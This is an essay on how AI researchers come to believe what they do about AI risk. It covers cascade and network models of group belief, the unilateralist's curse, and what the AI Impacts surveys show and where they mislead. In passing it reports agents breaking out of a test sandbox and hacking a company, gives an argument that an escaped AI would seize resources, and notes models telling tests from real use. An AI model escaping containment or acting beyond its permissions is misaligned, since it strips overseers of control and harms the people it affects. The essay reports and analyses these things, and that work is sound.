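# How research communities come to understand AI risk, and whether efforts to improve their reasoning work

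## What it means for a research community to understand AI risk better

Researchers who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it may become. Some expect advanced systems to cause human extinction if companies keep building them with present methods, while others see no such danger. A field's collective epistemics is how well its members, as a group, gather evidence, share it and form accurate beliefs. Over the past decade, some people have tried to improve the collective epistemics of AI risk by surveying researchers and publishing the answers, running forecasting tournaments, getting sceptics and worried people to work together, and drafting joint reports. Researchers can study whether these efforts work without first deciding how large the risk is.

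People disagree about several kinds of AI risk. One is misuse, such as using AI to break into computers or get help with a biological weapon. Another is accidents, as when a model invents facts or writes faulty code. The most disputed is loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems available then lacked the capabilities for this. The concern is about later systems, usually in scenarios that start with people delegating to AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, describes people handing over more and more power as AI automates the economy. In a faster version, AI agents (systems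 that act with little supervision) take dangerous steps while pursuing a goal that a person set.

Governments can count cases of AI-assisted fraud but not losses of control. For risks that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. This leaves policymakers with what they call an "evidence dilemma": early measures may be useless or harmful, but if policymakers wait for proof, the harm may come first. So researchers' beliefs partly substitute for evidence. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI, cited a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. He said their median estimate was roughly a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, though the figure depends on which survey question is used.

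Beliefs also steer research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of what safety researchers should work on, has a separate heading for loss-of-control risk assessment. Whether a funder pays for such work depends on whether they trust the people behind the list or think the danger is imaginary. Similarly, in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a University College London team valued their survey of over 4,000 researchers for showing how the people with the most influence over the technology see its risks, rather than as a source of predictions.

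### How far apart the views are

Most of the public argument is about one number, the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. People often call this number "p(doom)"; a plainer name is "catastrophe estimate". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects or power, though the wording varies between studies.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers it effectively zero (Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Neither side has moderated its position since. In September 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said in a CNN story carried by Scripps News that he thinks the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies. The alignment researcher Paul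 Christiano gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A few weeks later LeCun told a reporter that extinction does not worry him "at all", although Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, are both deeply concerned (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

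Other critics decline to give numbers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found the same split when it asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 60–80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a figure. People who refuse to give an estimate may not think the risk is low, so anyone who averages the answers has to decide how to treat the refusals.

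Even people who give figures attach them to different events. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked about extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gives more than 10% to AI killing all humans within the next decade. That outcome is one of those the newspaper asked about, so a consistent person must give the newspaper's question at least as high a probability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 10–25% for "civilizational catastrophe", which might leave survivors. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* treats these figures as estimates of the same thing. Some of the apparent disagreement between experts probably comes from such differences in what they are estimating.

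People disagree about how seriously to take any of the figures. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the risk is unquantifiable and that a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics. Hinton partly agrees. He calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

### Two ideas behind the worry

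Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, then test whether it does what they wanted. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

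Misalignment is not always catastrophic. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned, but the result is mostly annoyance. Arguments that misalignment could lead to extinction usually rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Soares gives a short version that does not require malice. Suppose a system has escaped human control and has some goal, no matter which. If more computers would help with that goal, it has a reason to acquire them. If it also places no value on human beings, it has no reason to keep the planet habitable while it builds.

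Sceptics reject different steps in the argument for AI risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which to many safety researchers looked like an early instance of what they had feared. LeCun thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked, inside badly designed sandboxes, and that competent engineers could have prevented the incident. Xing doubts that AI systems could go from acting in software to causing physical harm, because making a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order, and because laws and supply-chain controls already stop most people who have a recipe for a chemical weapon. Khlaaf adds that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet.

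Soares answers that the details don't matter, because a system that had improved itself far enough would find methods no human has imagined. Xing calls that sort of appeal "handwaving". One crux (a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger question) seems to be whether someone who warns of a catastrophe must be able to describe how it would happen. That question concerns the standard of proof more than any fact about AI, so more news about hacked companies won't settle it.

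### Four things that could improve

"Understanding AI risk better" could mean at least four things, and a community could improve on one of them while getting worse on another.

The most obvious way for a community to understand AI risk better is to become more accurate, or closer to the truth. Researchers can check many of the smaller questions directly, such as whether a nuclear control system has a link to the internet, or whether AI models can tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that the latter has become more common, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. A worrier who learns the first fact and a sceptic who learns the second both become more accurate. The estimated probability of catastrophe is harder to check. The best available standard is the probability that someone who had all the present evidence and reasoned well about it would give, and no one knows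 that figure.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance will happen. This is a weaker property than accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A colleague who says 80% on a third of mornings and 5% on the rest, and whose forecasts come true at those rates, is equally well calibrated and far more useful. The colleague would also do better under scoring rules, which combine forecasts and outcomes into a single score. Calibration on human extinction can't be checked this way, because there is no series of cases to compare with the forecasts and nobody would be left to do it. Investigators therefore test people on nearer questions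 and hope that the skill carries over. It may, but a good record of forecasting AI capabilities a year ahead is only weak evidence for trusting a forecast about 2050.

A community might also come to understand the other side's reasons. A fair test is whether a sceptic can state the argument from instrumental convergence in a way Soares would accept, and whether Soares can do the same for Xing's objection. Much of the public debate fails this test because people explain their opponents' motives instead of their arguments. LeCun says that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push" and speaks of paranoia. Field compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science, although he also warns against undue alarmism. Either man could be right about why his opponents hold their views, but that would not show whether AI is dangerous. People can come to understand each other's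 arguments much better without changing their estimates of the risk.

Understanding AI risk better also includes knowing what colleagues think, because this affects who speaks up. A researcher may keep her worry about extinction to herself if she wrongly supposes that her peers find it silly, or keep quiet about her doubts if she wrongly supposes that they all believe in it. Such beliefs are much easier to check than beliefs about the future, since one can ask the colleagues, but the answers need careful interpretation. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The UCL team asked researchers in more than 90 countries what worries them most, and reports "a very different story" from that of a field fixated on existential threat. Both could be right, because Coxon was talking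 about people at the leading companies, and a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Average concern is much easier to measure than any of these, but a change in it does not show whether a community understands the risk better. Suppose the members of a university department give an average catastrophe estimate of 8%. A gripping speaker warns them about the risk, and the average rises to 16%. A month later a witty debunker visits, and it falls to 4%. The first visit brought the average closer to the right figure only if that figure is above 12%, and the second only if it is below 10%. At least one visit therefore made the average less accurate, though the members may well have enjoyed both and felt wiser after each. The averages alone cannot show which visit it was. The average would also stay the same if the high and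 low estimators talked at length, understood each other for the first time and moved equally far towards the middle.

Readers may suspect that "improving epistemics" means persuading people to worry about AI. Many of the people who run or fund this kind of work are worried about AI, and some studies give grounds for the suspicion. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and his first stated objective was to identify the most persuasive arguments for AI safety and the key objections to it. He randomly assigned each participant one of four passages. In three of them, a writer (Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner) warns about advanced technology. The fourth, the baseline, was a WIRED news story about AI that does not discuss existential risk, so no participant read a sceptic's argument. A design like this can usefully show how much a warning changes people's views compared with no warning,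 but it cannot show whether their views became more accurate.

Field also found that the participants least concerned about catastrophe were the least familiar with AI safety concepts, and he suggests that communicators begin by teaching those concepts. He may be right, but people who find an idea implausible tend not to read about it, so the lack of concern may have come first. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could just as easily conclude that they should be taught statistics.

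Investigators can guard against this in two ways. They can give participants the best arguments on both sides, in random order or to separate groups, and see whether people just follow whatever they read last. They can also ask for forecasts on questions that will be answered within months or years, and then score them. If people who went through a workshop forecast better than those who didn't, the workshop did more than persuade them. Persuasion isn't bad in itself, since people persuaded by a sound argument become more accurate. The problem is measuring only persuasion and reporting it as accuracy. I think these checks work well for near-term questions but poorly for extinction, because forecasts of extinction will never be scored.

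The efforts are of three kinds. Some people work on open communication, so that researchers hear the arguments and say what they think. Others work on calibration, by making forecasts that are later scored, or on shared models of the problem, such as common definitions, scenarios and lists of cruxes. The evidence about these efforts comes from very different sources. Theorists have worked out how a group of sensible people can settle on a false belief. Survey teams have put similar questions to AI researchers over several years, and others have tested which arguments researchers know and what they think their colleagues believe. Interviewers have discussed the arguments with researchers and tried reading material on them, and experimenters have done something similar with the public. Forecasting tournaments provide scores, at least on questions that resolve in time. In structured disagreements,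 sceptics and people worried about AI risk follow agreed rules to find the cruxes between them, and large groups of experts have negotiated joint reports and statements. Finally, there are cases in which laboratories or their employees disclosed what they knew or feared. These cases involved real stakes but had no control group.

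## How informed groups reach wrong beliefs: the theory

A group can settle on a false belief even when every member reasons well and the members together hold plenty of good evidence. In the early 1990s, economists worked out one way this happens, and following their argument takes only a little arithmetic.

### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who choose in turn and see what earlier people chose, but not why. Each person also has some evidence that nobody else sees. An information cascade starts when the earlier choices outweigh any private evidence the next person could have, so she does best to copy them.

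Suppose researchers take turns announcing whether they think a new safety technique works. At the start, both answers are equally likely. Each researcher has run one private experiment that gives the right answer two times out of three. Each hears the earlier announcements but not the results behind them, and wants only to be right.

Ada goes first and announces her own result, since she has nothing else to go on. Ben can therefore work out what Ada found. If his result matches hers, he gives the same answer. If it conflicts, the two results cancel out. Suppose that people follow their own result when the evidence is tied, so that Ben's announcement also reveals what he found. If Ada and Ben disagreed, Carla, who goes third, follows her own result, as Ada did. If they agreed, she knows of two results pointing one way, and her own can't outweigh them, so she repeats their answer whatever she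 found. Dev therefore learns nothing from her announcement. He is in the same position as Carla and repeats the same answer, and so does everyone after him.

Ada and Ben are both right with probability (2/3)² = 4/9 and both wrong with probability (1/3)² = 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9), which is 20%.

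In the original paper, people whose evidence is evenly balanced toss a coin, which makes the group wrong more often. Ben's announcement no longer reveals his result, so one misleading experiment and an unlucky toss can start a wrong cascade. The probability of a correct cascade is p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)), where p is the reliability of each signal. For p = 2/3 this is 5/7, so the group goes wrong about 29% of the time.

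Copying does help the individual researcher, who would be wrong 33% of the time if she ignored everyone else. But the group wastes nearly all of its evidence. If 101 researchers ran independent experiments and took a majority vote, the vote would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. The same 101 people speaking in turn are wrong about 20% of the time, because nobody hears about any result after the first matching pair. The vote is this accurate only if the experiments err independently. If all 101 relied on one flawed benchmark, they would all be wrong together. When people speak in turn, the outcome also depends on the order of the results. If the first four are right, right, wrong, wrong, everyone settles on the truth, but if the two wrong ones come first, the same evidence produces a false consensus.

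A wrong consensus can form without anyone in the queue being overconfident. A researcher who understands the process gives the consensus an 80% chance of being right before she looks at her own result, and 80% of such consensuses are right, so she is perfectly calibrated. The mistake is to count a thousand announcements as a thousand experiments. Because the consensus rests on so little evidence, one published contrary experiment can be enough to break it, even if that experiment is no better than anyone's private one. The next researcher then has reason to use her own result again.

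A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in their review *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. If everyone knows that Ada's experiments are a little more reliable than other people's, Ben defers to her even when his result conflicts with hers, and so does everyone else. The consensus then rests on one experiment and is wrong almost a third of the time. A weak public report has the same effect if it comes out before anyone has spoken. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority, which guards against such deference.

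It is harder to say how often real professions behave this way. One example in the 1992 paper is tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed on millions of children without support from controlled studies. In 1938 some English regions had half the national rate and others three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone found was local medical opinion. Local cascades could explain this variation, but so could surgeons doing what their teachers told them. The paper suggests that scientific theories can spread in a similar way, since few physicists can examine the evidence for every major theory and most have to accept others' conclusions.

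The laboratory evidence is cleaner. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews experiments in which people get private information and guess in turn. In these experiments, groups mostly waste information, as the theory predicts, but individuals are less predictable. Some follow their own information when they would do better to copy, which helps everyone who guesses after them. But people also fail to notice that late guesses in a long run of matching guesses add no new information, and strong signals that should break a cascade don't always do so.

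### Reasons and conclusions

If Ada, Ben and the rest had described their experiments instead of announcing answers, the cascade could not have become permanent. Everyone would have seen the contrary results, and a long enough run of them would have changed the group's mind. With enough researchers, the group would almost certainly have reached the truth. The members are equally intelligent and honest in both cases, which differ only in whether they share their reasons or their conclusions.

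Much of what people hear about AI risk consists of conclusions, such as signatures on a statement, a survey median or a famous professor's probability estimate. A newcomer who learns that a thousand researchers hold a view on AI risk can't tell how many of them examined the question themselves and how many deferred to others.

Finely graded conclusions are usually better than crude ones, because if people can express every small change in their belief, for example by stating an exact probability, others can often work back to the evidence. But a few extra options may not be enough. In one example from the review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the truth is either 0 or 1, signals are right 70% of the time, and each person's loss is the square of the distance between her answer and the truth. If she can answer only 0 or 1, the first person follows her signal, with an expected loss of 0.3. If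 she can also answer ½, she does so whatever her signal is, because her expected loss is then only 0.25. The next person then learns nothing from her answer, and everyone settles on ½. With five evenly spaced options, the group does much better. An AI researcher who always says "nobody knows" may be protecting herself in the same way while keeping a useful hunch from her colleagues.

Sharing exact probabilities causes a different problem when people talk repeatedly. If Ben moves towards Ada's estimate and Ada later moves towards Ben's, she is partly counting her own opinion twice. Zollman explains that when people keep averaging their neighbours' opinions, the group gives too much weight to whoever has the most connections. Two experiments found this bias towards the initial guesses of well-connected people. Someone who hears five colleagues say 10% should therefore ask whether they all got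 the figure from the same source.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

If two people respect each other's judgement, it seems odd for them to keep disagreeing once each has heard the other's view. Robert Aumann made this precise in a 1976 theorem, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) summarise in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The theorem concerns people who update their probabilities on evidence by Bayes' rule and have common priors, meaning that they would give the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Their rationality and their posteriors (the probabilities they hold after seeing their evidence) are common knowledge: each person knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Under these conditions, their posteriors must be identical.

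Suppose Ada's experiment favours the technique and Ben's does not, so her posterior is 2/3 and his is 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's result, and both move to 1/2.

The theorem guarantees agreement but not accuracy. If two people each toss a fair coin out of the other's sight, each will put the chance that the coins match at 50%, however their own coin landed. They agree, and hearing the other's estimate teaches them nothing. But if one of them said "heads", the other would know whether the coins match.

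Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem tells us much about practical disputes, and they especially question its assumption of identical priors. Two people who have read the same papers on AI may have started with different views about how often dire warnings come true, in which case the theorem doesn't imply that they will agree. It is also hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. Some AI experts refuse to give an estimate, and LeCun suspects many people in AI safety of pushing an agenda, so he has little reason to treat their figures as honest summaries of evidence. The theorem also assumes Bayesian reasoners, which people only roughly approximate.

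So a lasting disagreement about AI doesn't prove that anyone is irrational, and even long, well-run exchanges between sceptics and worried people could easily fail to close the gap. The theorem is still useful as a checklist for two people who disagree. They can ask whether they have different evidence, started from different assumptions or don't believe each other, and sharing papers resolves only the first of these problems.

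### When communication ends the search too early

Sharing the evidence itself can also backfire if people's beliefs determine what evidence they collect next. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) studies this with a computer model, which can be pictured as a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time, but not whether the new one works slightly more or slightly less often. It actually works 50.1% of the time. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, she gives the drug she favours to 1,000 patients, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with.

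If every doctor sees every result, one unlucky batch can lead them all to stop prescribing the new drug, and then no new data arrive to correct the mistake. If the doctors instead form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, fewer of them see the bad batch. Someone probably keeps prescribing the drug and eventually persuades the others with her good results. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to settle on an answer but were more often right.

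The ring's advantage depended heavily on the settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model at least 10,000 times for each combination of settings they tried. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2% when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The ring also added little in large groups. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the ring found the better drug in 100% of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the fully connected group do better than the sparse one, but they could detect no difference in most of the range they explored, whereas Zollman had claimed that sparse networks did better at any setting.

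Isolation helps when learning is hard because there are few researchers, samples are small, and the options have nearly equal merit. Some research on controlling advanced AI probably fits that description. But this doesn't mean safety researchers should talk to each other less, because Rosenstock and colleagues note that a group can get the same protection from stubborn or exploratory members who keep testing an unpopular option, or from demanding more data before anyone drops a theory. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, full communication works better than a ring when members often try the option they think is worse. A funder could apply this by paying a few people to keep working on an approach that most have abandoned, while letting them read everything the others publish.

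### Pluralistic ignorance

When people don't say what they think, a group can also be wrong about its own members' views. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most members think.

In a hypothetical department of 100 researchers, 60 privately worry about extinction from AI. Each would say so if she believed that at least half of her colleagues agreed, but otherwise stays quiet to avoid looking foolish. Nobody has spoken yet, so each worried researcher takes her colleagues' silence as a sign that they aren't worried. She then stays silent too, which misleads the others in the same way.

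The people in the department have not changed their minds about AI and are wrong only about what their colleagues think, although from the outside this looks like a cascade. A cascade breaks when new evidence about the subject arrives, but an anonymous ballot could end the department's silence without anyone learning anything about AI. If the ballot shows that 60 people are worried, each of them learns that many colleagues share the worry, which is what they were waiting for before speaking. The ballot wouldn't help if they were keeping quiet for fear of an employer who punishes such talk, because the employer could still punish them after seeing the result.

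Observers often can't tell whether people go along with a group because of social pressure or because they take others' views as information. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave wrong answers about the length of lines after hearing others do so. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the subjects may have treated the others' answers as information, rather than yielding to social pressure as many readers believe. To find out which, an investigator has to ask people in private what they believe and what they think others believe, as some surveys of AI researchers have done.

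### The unilateralist's curse

All this seems to favour openness, but the best-known theoretical argument for restraint concerns information that could do harm. Suppose five laboratories have each found an easy way to make AI models help with a biological weapon. Publishing it would help people build defences but would also help attackers. Each laboratory cares only about the common good and publishes if it thinks the benefits outweigh the harms. If publication would do more harm than good, the method will still be released if just one laboratory overestimates the benefits enough. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

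In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error. If p is the chance that one agent wrongly sees a harmful act as good, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one agent goes wrong 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. The highest estimate decides whether anyone acts, even though an average of the five would be far more reliable.

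Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone hold back enough to cancel this bias. They might share their data and reasoning, or take a vote and abide by it. If they can't communicate, each can imagine the vote, or set a higher bar for acting when more people could act. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for deferring to the group is "comply in action, defy in thought". People who follow it don't have to pretend to agree, so the group keeps its diversity of beliefs. One precedent is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments with recombinant DNA. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference settled on guidelines in February 1975.

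One objection is that much progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most people with the same clearance would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the failures, and that outsiders might deserve a vote. They also grant that when people deferred too much to authority, the curse may have done good on balance by countering that deference. But then anyone who invokes the curse needs evidence from outside the model that the group in question isn't already too timid.

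Deciding who counts as the group is a serious difficulty for AI companies. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the work was a bad idea never acquired the ability. Most of the people who could reveal what a laboratory knows chose to work there. Pluralistic ignorance makes the imagined vote even less reliable. If most insiders privately favour disclosure but each believes that the others oppose it, everyone who follows the rule will stay silent.

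The curse also applies to blocking. If any one of 30 signatories can strike a sentence from a joint report, the person with the lowest opinion of the sentence decides, and too little gets through. So the curse isn't a reason for silence in general. It gives researchers the strongest reason to withhold hazardous details that can't be retracted once public, such as a working method for making a pathogen, and much less reason to hide their catastrophe estimates or the general arguments behind them.

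### Applying the models to AI researchers

Each side of the debate about AI risk can use these models to explain the other side's beliefs, and the models fit both explanations equally well. A sceptic can say that worry about AI spread from a few early writers whose followers copied them, and a worried person can say that indifference spread in the same way from a few eminent professors. Researchers as a whole are too divided for one cascade to explain what they believe, though smaller circles might each have their own. To show that a particular circle is in a cascade, someone would need to know what its members believed before they heard from each other, but surveys usually reach people after they have influenced each other for years.

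The theory also leaves open how such a process ends. If there is some chance of a signal strong enough to outweigh any consensus, a group in the cascade model eventually reaches the truth. But Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish a world where such signals are extremely rare from one where they don't exist, and very slow learning can look the same as learning that has stopped. Rosenstock and colleagues add that nobody has a good sense of which real communities match which network models. They treat the models as descriptions of possibilities that deserve a closer look.

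Zollman's model is also hard to apply to AI risk because its doctors get results from their patients in every round, while nobody gets results on human extinction. A group could argue for decades about the probability of catastrophe without the feedback that lets the simulated doctors recover from a bad start. The model could apply to a narrower question that researchers can test repeatedly, such as whether a monitoring method catches an AI system that deceives its users.

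## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

One way to find out what AI researchers privately think is to survey thousands of them individually and repeat the survey later. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Claims that AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% or 10% are often based on one of these surveys.

### Whom AI Impacts asked, and what

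AI Impacts sends its surveys to authors who recently published at leading AI venues, regardless of their reputation or interest in risk. In 2016 and 2022, the venues were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The 2016 survey got 352 responses. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors and got 738 responses, a response rate of 17%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the much larger 2023 wave. The team recruited from three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 did not work. In a pilot, people replied substantially more often when offered $50, so the team offered that amount to everyone for a survey that took about 16 minutes. They got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses.

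AI Impacts ran the latest wave in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team invited 19,874 people from the same six venues, and 2,052 (10%) responded. Removing respondents who had been invited by mistake left 1,580.

The wording has stayed almost the same across the surveys. Some respondents are asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They are told to assume that science continues without major disruption and to ignore whether anyone would use the machines. Other respondents are asked about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

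Respondents answer two kinds of question about catastrophe. In the older kind, they assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 they have also estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version of this question gives future AI advances as the cause, a second specifies human inability to control AI, and a third, added in 2023, sets a limit of 100 years. Each respondent gets one version at random.

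| Wave | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour | "Extremely bad" outcome, median (mean) | Extinction or disempowerment, general version, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% (14%) | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% (9%) | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | – | 10% (18.3%) |

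The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents give very high figures. In 2024, 26% of respondents across the three versions combined gave at least a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment.

Surveyed researchers have not always been more pessimistic about AI's effects when they expected it sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%.

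A small change in people's answers could have doubled the median on the general question from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of the people who got this question gave at least 10%. For the median to reach 10% in 2024, at least half must have done so. If most people answer in round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as a few more people in every hundred pick the higher figure. The share of people who gave at least 10% is more informative. Across the three versions, it was about 47% in 2023 (weighting each version by its number of respondents) and 51% in 2024. Chance alone would not usually produce a change this big, but the fall in the response rate could have produced it without anyone becoming more worried.

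### How the wording moves the dates

In the latest wave, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but every job only by 2098. This is odd because a job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job. The gap was even larger in the three earlier waves.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 56-year gap. They call it a framing effect (a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question) if respondents understood both questions to be about the same event. The order of the questions may matter. Before people estimate when all jobs will be automatable, they give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then try to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the jobs hardest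 to automate may well give a later date than someone asked only about "every task". Also, only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues undisrupted. That could explain part of the gap, but respondents would have to expect a lot of disruption for it to explain all 56 years.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It gives the other half fixed years and asks for the probabilities. In 2023, the first group put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

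The published dates also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. Each person gives three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points and average all the curves. The 50% year is when the averaged curve reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgement calls.

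Averaging can also make the 50% year very sensitive to a few people's answers. Suppose 51 out of 100 respondents are sure machines will be able to do every job by 2050, and the other 49 are sure this won't happen before 2200. The averaged curve crosses 50% by 2050. If two of the 51 switch to the other view, it doesn't cross until after 2200. Real answers are less extreme, but the curve for jobs is fairly flat. In the 2023 survey it took 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, while the curve for tasks took 20. At those average slopes, a shift of five percentage points in opinion moves the date for jobs by about ten years and the date for tasks by two or three. So the fall from 2116 to 2098 may reflect a smaller change of opinion than it seems to.

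A headline that gives only 2042 or only 2098 is therefore misleading. Changes in the answers to one question are more reliable than the dates themselves, because the question's wording stays the same from wave to wave. The HLMI date moved earlier in every wave, though by only a year between 2016 and 2022. (AI Impacts first put the 2022 date at 2059, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and Grace and colleagues later gave 2060.) In 2022 the date for full automation moved later, but it has moved earlier since.

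The catastrophe estimates depend less on wording, though they aren't fully consistent either. In 2023 the median was 5% on the general version and 10% on the version about losing control of AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. But the share of respondents giving at least 10% was 47% on one version and 51% on the other, and two random groups of this size could differ that much by chance.

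A study of the public by Ezra Karger and colleagues is more worrying. They showed college graduates examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". The graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower than people who got the ordinary question. If AI researchers react the same way, they may write "5%" just to mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts replies in the *FAQ* on its methods that someone who means 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, and that it's hard to see why they would type 5. It also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have presumably come across other small probabilities, give similar or slightly higher figures than those who haven't. This is a good reply to the idea that respondents mistyped tiny numbers, but it doesn't show that they have a stable number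 in mind.

### The people who didn't reply

When nine out of ten people don't respond to a survey, its accuracy depends heavily on what they would have said. In the latest wave, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If non-respondents were half as likely to do so (25.5%), the share among everyone invited would be 0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × 25.5%, or about 28%.

If the true figure were 28%, the more worried researchers would have to respond at nearly three times the rate of everyone else to make up 51% of respondents. Out of every 1,000 people invited, about 280 would be in the more worried group, and 51 of them (18%) would respond, compared with 49 (7%) of the other 720.

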